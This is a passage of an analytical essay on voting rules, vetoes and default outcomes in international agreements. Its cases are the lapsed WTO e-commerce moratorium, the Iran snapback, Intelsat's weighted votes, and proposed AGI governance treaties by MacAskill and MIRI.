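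Indonesia said that the moratorium covered only the transmission, not the film or software transmitted. It asked for a footnote to that effect in 2017, and the next year it created a tariff category for digital goods with a duty of zero. On Indonesia's reading, the moratorium covered almost nothing of value, because nearly all the value of a download is in its content. On the broadest reading, it covered anything sent over the internet, which would now include paid access to an AI model run abroad. The members never agreed on a definition. They also could not have enforced one through the WTO's dispute system, because the moratorium was a political declaration outside the agreements that the system covers. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, suggests that the practical difficulty of charging duties on downloads deterred governments more than the moratorium did.

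At the 2022 conference in Geneva, the three countries, together with Pakistan and Sri Lanka, threatened to block the renewal. Members reached a deal only in the final days.

### A firmer end date in Abu Dhabi

eTrade for all's *WTO e-commerce Moratorium* compares the wording of successive renewals. In 2017 the ministers extended the moratorium until their next session. In 2022 they added a date, 31 March 2024, on which it would expire if the next conference came too late, unless ministers or the General Council, which meets between conferences, decided to extend it.

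The next conference met in Abu Dhabi in February and March 2024. Fifty-eight members pressed for another extension, while Brazil and Pakistan joined India, Indonesia and South Africa in trying to end the moratorium. One draft would have had all members "agree to terminate" it. But as South Centre points out, termination would also have needed consensus, so any supporter could have blocked it. The opponents were better off with no decision, because the moratorium would then lapse on 31 March. India and Indonesia proposed that the text not mention it.

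Minutes before the closing session, the members agreed to extend the moratorium until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. Its opponents got a promise of more research on how it affected development. The WTO's *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024), the last draft of the decision, ends with a sentence they also won: "The moratorium and the Work Programme will expire on that date." The work programme was the set of discussions on digital trade that members had begun in 1998.

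That sentence changed less than it seemed to, because the previous extension would also have run out without a new decision, and members could still adopt another moratorium by consensus. But nobody could now claim that the moratorium continued by custom, and postponing a conference could no longer prolong it.

### The deadlock in Yaoundé

By the time ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026, the old opponents had mostly dropped their objections. India, whose exports of digitally delivered services had reached $328 billion a year, was ready to extend the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions to 2030 if members also settled a separate dispute over patent and copyright complaints. Indonesia kept quiet. The University of Melbourne blog Indonesia at Melbourne links this silence to a trade deal in which the country had promised the United States not to charge such duties.

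Members now disagreed about how long the moratorium should last. The United States and 24 other members wanted it to be permanent, while Brazil and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states wanted it to last until the next conference. The United States later lowered its demand to an extension until the end of 2030. BusinessWorld's *US vows to seek WTO alternatives after Cameroon meeting* (2026) reports that Brazil raised its offer from two years to four, with a review halfway through, but could not get enough support. The talks ended in the early hours of 30 March without an extension.

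The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an agreement among the other 164 members. A Brazilian diplomat, quoted in The Star's *WTO talks hit deadlock on eCommerce duties* (2026), replied that "the United States wanted the sky". Both accounts are incomplete, because Brazil and Turkey refused the long extension and the United States refused the two-year extension that members had routinely accepted before. When extending a rule requires consensus, its supporters can veto each other's versions, and the rule then lapses by default.

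Brazil had other reasons to hold out. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, thinks frustration over stalled talks on agriculture best explains Brazil's position. Keith Rockwell, a former WTO official, told Reuters that Americans would once have "swallowed hard" and made concessions because they felt responsible for the trading system. The United States was also using the moratorium as leverage by accepting a plan for WTO reform only if the extension was longer than two years. Participants from Africa, Asia and South America told Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, that the American strategy was largely to blame.

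Agreement was also harder because many ministers with the authority to compromise had left Yaoundé before the deadline that was supposed to press them into a deal. Cameroon later complained that most ministers leave such conferences after about two days, before the decisions begin, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026).

If 164 members really supported the American text, they could easily have passed it by a vote under Article IX. But a government that forced a vote on digital duties would have to expect votes on farm subsidies or drug patents, which it might lose. Brazil, unlike a small shareholder at the IMF, therefore had no reason to fear being outvoted.

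### After the lapse

The United States kept its offer open until the General Council met on 6 and 7 May. Turkey then said it would no longer block a temporary extension, but Brazil still objected, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026). In *WTO General Council Meeting*, the American ambassador, Barloon (2026), told the other members that his country would not "sit idly and wait for 166 Members to agree". The EU said in July that only a moratorium covering every member would give businesses certainty, but the General Council met again in October without restoring the moratorium.

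Supporters have meanwhile made promises to each other. Nineteen members, including the United States, agreed in May not to charge duties on one another's transmissions, and the group soon grew to 23. A separate group of 67 members is putting into effect a digital trade agreement that permanently bans such duties among its parties. Adding that agreement to the WTO's rules also requires consensus, and other members have blocked it. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States objected even to the WTO's director-general looking after the document.

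Few consumers will have noticed the lapse. Ambey found little sign in July that countries were rushing to impose duties. Before charging one, a customs office would have to decide what a download is worth, where it came from and when it crossed the border. The lapse has mattered more in trade negotiations. Jose reports that the United States has used the threat of tariffs on ordinary goods to get individual countries to agree to permanent bans on digital duties, and some of these deals lack the exceptions that trade agreements normally contain. A developing country that wanted to stay free to set its own policy may therefore end up with less freedom than it had under the moratorium.

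### The Iran deal's timetable

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Six days later the Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, by 15 votes to none. Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The limits were meant to extend this "breakout time" to at least a year, but they had end dates.

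| Date | What would expire |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN restrictions on trade in conventional weapons |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on missile technology |
| October 2025 | Resolution 2231, including the power to restore sanctions |
| January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium |
| January 2031 | The limits on enrichment (3.67%) and on the uranium stockpile (300 kg) |
| January 2036 | Monitoring of centrifuge production |
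| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore |

Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date. Iran also agreed to provisionally apply a stricter inspection agreement with the IAEA and to seek its ratification by October 2023.

Nobody could extend the nuclear limits without Iran's consent, so the default, expiry, favoured Iran. The default in Yaoundé likewise favoured the country that least needed the moratorium.

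### A veto that protected the sanctions

Resolution 2231 lifted the sanctions that the Security Council had imposed on Iran between 2006 and 2010. Western governments worried that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new ones. The negotiators solved this with a procedure known as the snapback:

1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of what it considers "significant non-performance" by another.
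2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return when the 30 days are up.

The resolution to keep the sanctions lifted needed nine votes and no veto. Any one of France, the United Kingdom or the United States could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing it, whatever the other 14 members wanted. In 1946 Gromyko had refused any arrangement that took away the Soviet veto over sanctions. In 2015 Russia accepted one, limited to a single country and to ten years. This required no amendment to the UN Charter, because every permanent member kept its veto and the Council would simply vote on keeping the sanctions lifted instead of on reimposing them.

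The United States was the first to try to use the snapback. President Trump had withdrawn from the deal in May 2018, but in August 2020 his government notified the Council of Iranian violations, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 members rejected that argument, and the Council's president took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, almost every other government ignored this, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021. Although the snapback was designed to be automatic, in practice it depended on members agreeing on who could trigger it.

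### August to October 2025

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and by 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60%. The snapback was due to expire with the rest of Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Extending it would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto, so France, Germany and the United Kingdom had to give notice by mid-September to use it. They offered to support a delay of up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. Dissatisfied with Iran's response, they notified the Council on 28 August.

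South Korea, which held the presidency, put the required resolution to a vote on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The resolution needed nine votes and received four, so it would have failed even if no member had held a veto.

If the Council had instead voted on a new resolution to impose the sanctions, and the same nine members had supported it, it would have had exactly enough votes, but Russia and China would have vetoed it.

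A week later, Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months to leave time for diplomacy. The vote was again four in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, and the sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September. They included an arms embargo, a ban on enriching uranium and restrictions on missile work.

Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European governments had lost the right to complain by breaking their own commitments, for example by keeping missile-related sanctions they were due to lift in 2023. They also argued that the Europeans had not properly used the deal's procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's violations were far more serious. On 18 October, the day Resolution 2231 would have expired, Iran, Russia and China wrote to the UN that the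 resolution had ended and that the Council's role in the matter was over.

The EU and the United Kingdom restored their own sanctions within days, but Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, said they would not enforce the UN ones. They could also still veto anything that needed a new decision, and in September 2026 they vetoed the extension of UN monitoring. Reversing the default gave the sanctions a legal basis that no state could veto, but it did not make Russia and China apply them.

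### Could Iran simply wait?

Critics of the deal thought its end dates would let Iran get close to a bomb while obeying every limit. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the US Congress in March 2015 that Iran could "get to the bomb by keeping the deal", because most restrictions would expire in about a decade. Meanwhile, Iran could sell its oil and, within limits, test more advanced centrifuges. Once the caps expired, it could install those centrifuges in large numbers and make its breakout time very short without breaking any rule. The snapback would also have expired by then. Netanyahu wanted the restrictions to stay until Iran changed its behaviour, including its threats against Israel. When Trump withdrew from the deal, he called the sunset clauses "totally unacceptable".

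Replacing the end date with a condition would have changed the default, but someone would have had to judge whether Iran had met the condition. If the Security Council had been the judge, the United States could have used its veto to keep the limits in place forever, and Iran would have known this before it signed.

The deal's defenders replied that Iran would not have accepted permanent limits, and that without a deal it would have had no limits beyond its ordinary obligations under the NPT. They also argued that fifteen years of tight restrictions would give other governments time to negotiate a successor agreement, and that inspectors would know much more about the programme when the limits ended. The ban on building a weapon would remain, and a future American president could still respond to a violation with sanctions or force.

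Iran kept to the main limits until a year after the United States left, as the IAEA repeatedly reported, which supports the defenders on one point. The deal then collapsed well before its main nuclear limits were due to expire, so the critics' prediction that Iran would wait for 2031 and then expand its programme as fast as it could remains untested. Their point about incentives still looks right, because Iran had less to gain by agreeing to extend the end dates as they came closer.

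### Four combinations

One state can block a decision under both the digital moratorium and the snapback, but the two have different defaults, meaning what happens if no decision is made. Majority voting could be paired with either default, which gives two more combinations.

| | One state can block a change to the default | A majority can change the default |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule lapses unless members renew it** | The state that minds the lapse least has the power. Example: the digital duties moratorium | The majority has the power, if enough of its members turn up and vote. Example: seats on the UN's AI panel |
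| **The rule continues unless members end it** | The state that wants the rule most has the power. Example: the Iran sanctions after a snapback notice | The majority has the power, but the rule survives if it is divided or absent. Example: the ozone limits, which two-thirds can change |

In the first combination, a state can gain from its veto even if it likes the rule. Suppose the United States would lose 10 units from a lapse and Brazil would lose 1. Brazil can demand a concession worth several units, because it risks only 1 if the United States refuses. If the United States concedes 3 units at every renewal, it gives up 15 units over a decade with two-year terms and 6 with five-year terms. This may partly explain why the two countries fought so hard over the length of the extension.

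A rule can outlive its purpose when a veto can block its repeal. The Security Council's 1990 sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so the United States and the United Kingdom could keep them in place for more than a decade, despite growing alarm at the harm to Iraqi civilians. The American lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto". The Council has since put end dates on many of its sanctions, so any permanent member can end those sanctions by vetoing their renewal.

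The default matters less under majority voting, but abstentions can still make it decisive, as they could in the chemical weapons and test ban councils.

The snapback also let one state change the default. The sanctions stayed lifted until a participant complained, and then returned unless the Council acted. An AI treaty could treat permissions the same way. Its members might allow a type of training run, but have the permission end 30 days after any member reported evidence of danger unless a majority voted to keep it. The most cautious government could then force a decision, but could not stop the training for good on its own. A member could abuse this to delay a rival, so the treaty would need to specify who may complain and on what evidence. The training would also have to pause during the 30 days, or the run might finish before the vote.

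## Weighted votes and a temporary agreement, from Intelsat to a proposed AGI project

A temporary agreement can stay in force until its members replace it, with no set end date. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat on such terms in August 1964, to build and run the first global system of communications satellites. The terms gave the United States more than half of the votes, and its allies accepted this partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a similar bargain for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can.

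### Who could block what in 1964

The United States had the technology and the money to build Intelsat's satellites alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States chose to work with partners because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. The likely alternative was a private system run by the telephone company AT&T, which would mainly have served rich countries. The United States negotiated with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia for about two years. It kept the talks out of the UN, partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country.

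Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, estimated from its international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, also counted, which raised the American share. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61 votes out of 100 for the United States, 8.4 for the United Kingdom and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. The European members had 30.5 in total, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5.

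Existing members' shares would shrink in proportion as new ones joined, but the newcomers' original shares could not total more than 17%. The American share could therefore never fall below 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%. Forethought instead gives a starting share of 60.1% and a minimum of 50.5%. But 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%, which is less than a majority, so the treaty's 61% fits better.

The members had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast settled ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone as long as members with at least 8.5 other votes attended. On fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, a proposal needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. The United States had 61 votes, so the threshold was 73.5. The allies had only 39 votes, so no such proposal could pass without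 the United States, which in turn needed at least 12.5 of the allies' votes.

For some decisions about the first satellites and the push for global coverage, the extra requirement fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5 if members could not agree within 60 days. The lower requirement greatly changed which allies the United States needed.

| Allies voting with the United States | Their votes | Enough at first (12.5) | Enough after 60 days (8.5) |
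|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | No | No |

At first, the allies had to withhold more than 26.5 votes to block an important proposal. The United Kingdom, France and West Germany had only 20.6 between them, so they needed help from smaller countries. A united Europe could block such a proposal, but only for 60 days if the decision was subject to the lower threshold. After that, Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly enough votes to let the United States go ahead. The United States had insisted on including these three in the talks as a counterweight to Europe.

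New members also weakened Europe's position. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to provide the 12.5 votes without a waiting period. The United States lost votes as Intelsat grew but had more partners to choose from. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, as often happens at the IMF, where members can also work out who would win a vote.

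### Twenty-seven months of renegotiation

All sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The Europeans therefore wanted to be able to renegotiate later, while the United States wanted the first terms to last as long as possible. Under the 1964 agreement, the members' committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The members aimed to have a new agreement in force by January 1970. If they missed that date, the 1964 terms would continue, so the United States had little to lose from slow talks.

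The conference opened in February 1969. The first head of the American delegation hoped to finish in one meeting, but the negotiations took 27 months, according to his eventual successor, Abbott Washburn (Seavey, 1985, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*). Japan and Australia put together the main compromise in 1970. The members agreed on the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, three years late.

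The United States made major concessions. Comsat, the American company that had managed the satellites, would hand over control to Intelsat's own staff after a six-year transition. The United States had wanted a single global system but accepted that Europe and others could set up regional ones. It also lost its majority, because no member of the new Board of Governors could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used the satellites. The other governors would share any excess equally.

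The text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981) provides two ways to pass a substantive decision if the governors are not unanimous. At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes can pass it, or all but three of the governors can, however many votes they hold. With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority, but on a board of 20, 17 other governors could still overrule it. It needed three other governors on its side to block a decision. The United States also lost its veto over amendments, because 85% of the member states could approve one even if they held few of the shares.

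One voting rule remained unclear. Countries that wanted a separate satellite system had to bring their plans to an assembly of all the members, which would decide by a two-thirds vote whether the plans would harm Intelsat. Its finding was only a recommendation. A letter published by the US State Department describes a disagreement over what would happen if neither side won two-thirds. Some thought an unfavourable finding also needed two-thirds, while the Americans and others thought failure to win a favourable one counted as unfavourable. On the American reading, a third of the members, rather than two-thirds, could have been enough to object successfully to a European satellite.

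The United States could legally have blocked the new agreement and kept its majority indefinitely. The agreement needed approval from two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the votes under the old one, and the United States still had more than half the votes. According to Washburn, Comsat's managers saw that an organization growing from 69 members to 79 during the talks could not remain under American control. Intelsat also needed other countries' ground stations and telephone traffic, and a member could leave on three months' notice. The United States probably kept its promise because it valued willing members more than a majority of the votes.

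Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. Its members privatized it in 2001, when it faced competition from cables and other satellites. An oversight body, ITSO, still has 149 member states.

### Fifty-two percent of an AGI project

MacAskill's plan, set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. The members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Unlike the draft treaties that would prohibit superintelligence, the plan would have its members eventually build it.

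Votes would depend on ownership of the project. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy another 23% in stages, but companies would get no votes. The last 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which mainly means not training models above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need the agreement of five others. The rest of the world could hold at most 48 votes, so it could never outvote the United States.

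Four founders acting together could block a major decision. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so, as could the four chip countries. The United States would therefore need at least one supporter from each group to win five of the eight. This is a stronger check than Intelsat's, under which the United States could get its way with the support of only the United Kingdom and France.

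The two-thirds share of the votes is harder to calculate because it depends on who has bought shares and whether countries in good standing can vote with theirs, which the plan does not specify. The plan would limit seats on the governing board to countries with more than 1% of the investment, which would exclude most countries in good standing. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% equally, each would have just under 1.9%, and five of them would have about 9.4%.

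| Shares that carry votes | Total votes | Two-thirds | Votes the United States needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine founders' | 67 | 44.7 | None |
| The founders' and all 23% for sale | 90 | 60 | 8 |
| All shares | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |

When the project starts and only the founders have votes, the United States would have a two-thirds majority alone. It would also have one if companies bought all the shares for sale. It would need other countries' votes only once the voting shares totalled more than 78. If other countries bought all the shares for sale, the support of any five other founders would be enough. If the countries in good standing could vote too, the United States would still be about 5 points short with five founders' support, and would need more founders or some outside support.

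These figures assume that unsold and non-voting shares do not count. If the treaty instead required two-thirds of all shares, the United States would at first need 14.7 of the 15 points held by the other founders. Each of the eight, even New Zealand, would then have a veto. The drafters could easily overlook this choice, but it would determine whether the United States could initially reach two-thirds alone or would need the votes of all the other founders.

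The requirement for six founders matters more, because it does not change as the project sells shares. The plan includes it, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves it out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States could make every major decision alone in the project's early years. It could also amend the treaty, including the deadline for replacing it.

The draft also leaves some important choices off its list of major decisions. For example, the organization could change the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold, apparently by simple majority, so the United States could do it alone. Enforcement is on the list, so the United States could veto action against itself if it broke the agreement, just as Baruch feared a violator would.

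MacAskill wants several governments involved mainly to reduce the risk that one leader uses AGI to become a dictator. A companion piece, *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of being inclined to seize power. If four leaders had to cooperate to do it, and their inclinations were independent, the chance that all four were so inclined would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. For decisions that need six founders, it would be 0.2⁶, or less than one in 10,000. For decisions the United States can make alone, it would still be 20%.

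The assumption that governments fail independently is doubtful, as it was for objections in consensus bodies. One reader replied to MacAskill and Hadshar that voters often have more in common with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so several democracies could fail together. Involving more governments still helps, but probably by much less than calculated.

### Five years after AGI

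The draft treaty would be an "interim arrangement". Its members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The 2045 deadline would apply only if they had not developed AGI by 2040.

MacAskill and Hadshar want temporary terms because they think the first AGI project could turn into a world government. By default, its governing board would decide what its AI systems were built to do. If those systems sped up AI research enough to produce superintelligence quickly, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy and disarm every other military. They argue that nobody knows how to design a good world government, and that the members would do it better after more thought and with AI's help. Their reasoning resembles Koremenos's argument that states limit an agreement's term when they are unsure how it will turn out.

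The proposal would also fix each country's share of the votes during the temporary period. If votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Giving each country one vote would prevent this, but about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Fixed, unequal shares avoid both problems but could become badly out of date, which is another reason to renegotiate them.

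The draft treaty does not state what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the old terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States would keep its 52% until the talks succeeded. If the terms lapsed, so would the ban on training advanced models elsewhere, when such models might be extremely dangerous. The old terms could also continue with a smaller American share, perhaps Intelsat's 40%, which would give the United States a reason to finish the talks on time.

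The United States could also dispute that the five years had begun. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether the project had developed AGI. The draft does not say who would choose the experts, and their appointment is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States might choose them.

The main problem is that a government that controlled AGI might refuse to renegotiate, and a better clause would not solve it. In 1964 all the parties expected the allies to catch up, and the United States traded later influence for control of the early decisions. Forethought acknowledges in its history of Intelsat that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance is going to increase. In MacAskill and Hadshar's scenario, it could increase enormously. Five years after AGI, the other members might have no leverage left, and their right to new terms would depend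 on American goodwill.

Maggi and Morelli's model raises the same worry, because in it outvoted countries comply only to preserve future cooperation. The United States needed its partners' ground stations in 1971, but a country with superintelligence might not need its partners for anything.

### Split keys and kill switches

The plan has two technical safeguards against an American takeover. The first protects the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The project would encrypt them and distribute the parts so that nobody could decrypt them without six of the nine founders. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography, which could work like this:

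1. The project chooses a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the secret key.
2. Each founder receives one other point on the polynomial's curve.
3. Any six points determine the whole curve and therefore the key.
4. Any five points are compatible with every possible key, so five founders together learn nothing about it.

The United States would therefore need five other founders to open the file, the same number it needs to win a major vote. This safeguard has one advantage over a voting rule, because a government that ignored a vote would still be unable to open the file without the missing pieces of the key.

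A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and whoever controlled those data centers might be able to copy the weights while the model was running. The US government could also train a replacement. The project would hire companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned, and their staff would know how the first model was made. MacAskill recommends splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

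The second safeguard is a kill switch in every data centre, which the leaders of all nine founders could access. The plan does not specify whether one founder could use it alone. If so, New Zealand, with less than 2% of the votes, could shut down the whole project. If several founders had to act together, a government that had already seized the data centres might disconnect the switches before the others agreed to use them.

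In a footnote to the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, Forethought concedes that the United States might well refuse the switches. It offers an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. The United States would find this easier to accept, but the American chips would survive, and they might be enough to run a finished model.

The allies would also have influence outside the treaty. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold its chipmaking machines, which nobody else can currently supply. But this threat would work best before the United States had all the chips it needed. The allies would therefore be in their strongest position before AGI, while the treaty would give them until five years after it.

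The allies could use their vote to bring forward the talks on permanent terms. Deployment is a major decision, so four founders could refuse to deploy the first AGI until the United States had agreed to those terms. The members would know less about how to govern AGI than they would five years later, but the allies could still bargain. Even this depends on the United States respecting the vote.

### The countries left out

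The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill accepts that their control would be unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give anyone outside the United States some say. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that allies could provide most of an international project's benefits by influencing a few decisions, while the United States handled the rest.

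Other countries would have very little power even if they bought every share for sale. When all shares could vote, the founders would have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. If they agreed, they could overrule all other countries. But if one founder with an equal share joined the opposition, the other eight would have only about 65%, and the proposal would fail.

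China could join as an ordinary member. To encourage it to do so, the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite Taiwan's importance to chipmaking. China would have to give up its own most advanced training runs and buy shares in a project whose decisions it could not block alone. If it refused to stop those runs, the members would cut it off from trade in AI. Like the Soviet Union in 1946, China would be giving up its own programme for rules it could not veto, and it might race ahead instead. Forethought lists racing and conflict among the disadvantages of leaving China out.

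MacAskill and Hadshar defend a small group of democracies partly by arguing that authoritarian rule has more support elsewhere. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military could be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. They also argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters adds far more moral diversity than going from those voters to everyone on Earth.

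That argument may be right about diversity, but it barely addresses fairness. A project that could automate most work would affect people in Nigeria and Brazil as much as people in Canada, but elected governments answer to their own voters. Because the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, Canadian and Japanese voters would often have no say either. Another reader of the piece doubted that elections would be enough of a check even inside the United States, since no democracy has faced a situation where its officials could gain so much power so quickly.

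Instead of votes, the plan offers excluded countries in good standing part of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. This could win some support, since the public judges international bodies partly by their results. But the United States and five other founders could decide that a country was no longer in good standing, and the draft treaty's text might allow the United States to do so alone.

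MacAskill has become less confident in the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will progress gradually and that companies will make their systems safe for commercial reasons, both of which weaken the case for an international project. Forethought does not plan to develop the idea further.

Intelsat also began as a small group of mostly rich countries. Its members opened it to others and in 1971 created an assembly in which every member country had one vote, which made the earlier exclusion easier to forgive. The AGI project could do the same, but only if the United States still had a reason to renegotiate.

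## From majority vote to veto in two draft treaties against superintelligence

MacAskill's plan would have the United States and its allies build AGI together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants nobody to build superintelligence until it can be done safely, and has drafted two treaties to prevent it until then. The treaties share most of their text, including a ban on training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. But under the first draft, a majority of a 15-member council could overrule the United States and China, while under the second, either country could block almost any decision.

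### A council of fifteen and a council of two

The first text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the OPCW and the IAEA. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats on its Executive Council, and a conference of all the parties would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Each council member would have one vote and no veto. If the members could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority would decide.

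The second text, which MIRI published that November, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the agency with a looser coalition. The coalition's council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus. Either country could also veto decisions by the coalition's technical staff.

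| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members | The United States and China, who may add others |
| Most decisions | Consensus for 24 hours, then a simple majority | Consensus |
| Inspecting a suspicious site | Simple majority | Consensus |
| A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
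| Amending the treaty | Every party must accept | The council's consensus is enough |

The notes to the September draft had already discussed starting with only the United States and China. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August 2025 talk on an earlier version, compared a deal between those two countries to the START treaties between Washington and Moscow. The September draft took the wider approach because it was meant to show what was possible if many governments recognized the danger. Its notes warned that a central agency requires more trust, and that governments might doubt its independence from its strongest members.

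Scher and colleagues give several reasons for the November design. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement would work without them, and powerful states will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. Neither country would trust the other, or an agency, to report whether the other was complying. The November text therefore has each country use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and requires the technical staff to share everything they learn with both countries. Scher and colleagues also argue that the fewer parties that have to approve a change, the more responsive the agreement will be.

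That last argument is correct that consensus is harder to reach with more members, but this is not a reason to prefer the November council to the September one, because the September council could settle a dispute by majority vote after a day. The stronger reason for the change is that the two countries with the most to give up might never sign the September draft.

MIRI has kept the second design. The version published under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) still has the United States and China leading the coalition. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the two-member council, its vetoes and the notice period for withdrawal. The summary differs mainly in emphasis. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues expected that other powerful states might join the council, whereas the summary describes a council consisting "initially and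 perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China.

### Thirty days to approve a lower limit

Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual computation. A model that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the legal limit, now takes 10²⁴ and is legal. Under either draft, the director-general could lower the limit to 10²³ the same day, because both allow immediate changes when waiting would be a security risk. Under both, the new limit would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

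Under the September draft, the lower limit needs eight votes to pass if all 15 council members vote. The council can meet with ten members, in which case six votes are enough. Even fewer could be enough if some of the ten abstained and the council, like the IAEA's board, did not count abstentions. The United States, China and Russia could all vote against the lower limit and still have to obey it.

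However, opponents could defeat the lower limit more easily by staying away than by voting. Defeating it in a full vote would take eight of the 15 members, but a boycott would take only six, because the council could not meet with nine members and the lower limit would lapse. The five permanent members could not prevent a meeting by themselves, since the ten elected members are exactly enough to hold one, but they would need only one elected member to join them. The drafters could fix this by keeping an emergency change in force until the council votes it down.

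Under the November draft, the lower limit lasts beyond 30 days only if the United States and China both approve it. If either refuses, the limit returns to 10²⁴, even if the rest of the coalition wants to keep the lower one. The emergency clause keeps the change in effect for those 30 days, but another clause lets each council member veto any decision by the technical staff, with no exception for emergencies. A member could therefore claim the right to cancel the lower limit on the first day, and the draft does not settle whether that claim would be correct.

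The veto would achieve less than this suggests, because any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft does not restrict their reasons for refusing. If China vetoed the lower limit, American inspectors could still refuse each run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, including those in China. The more cautious of the two powers would therefore usually get its way on large training runs.

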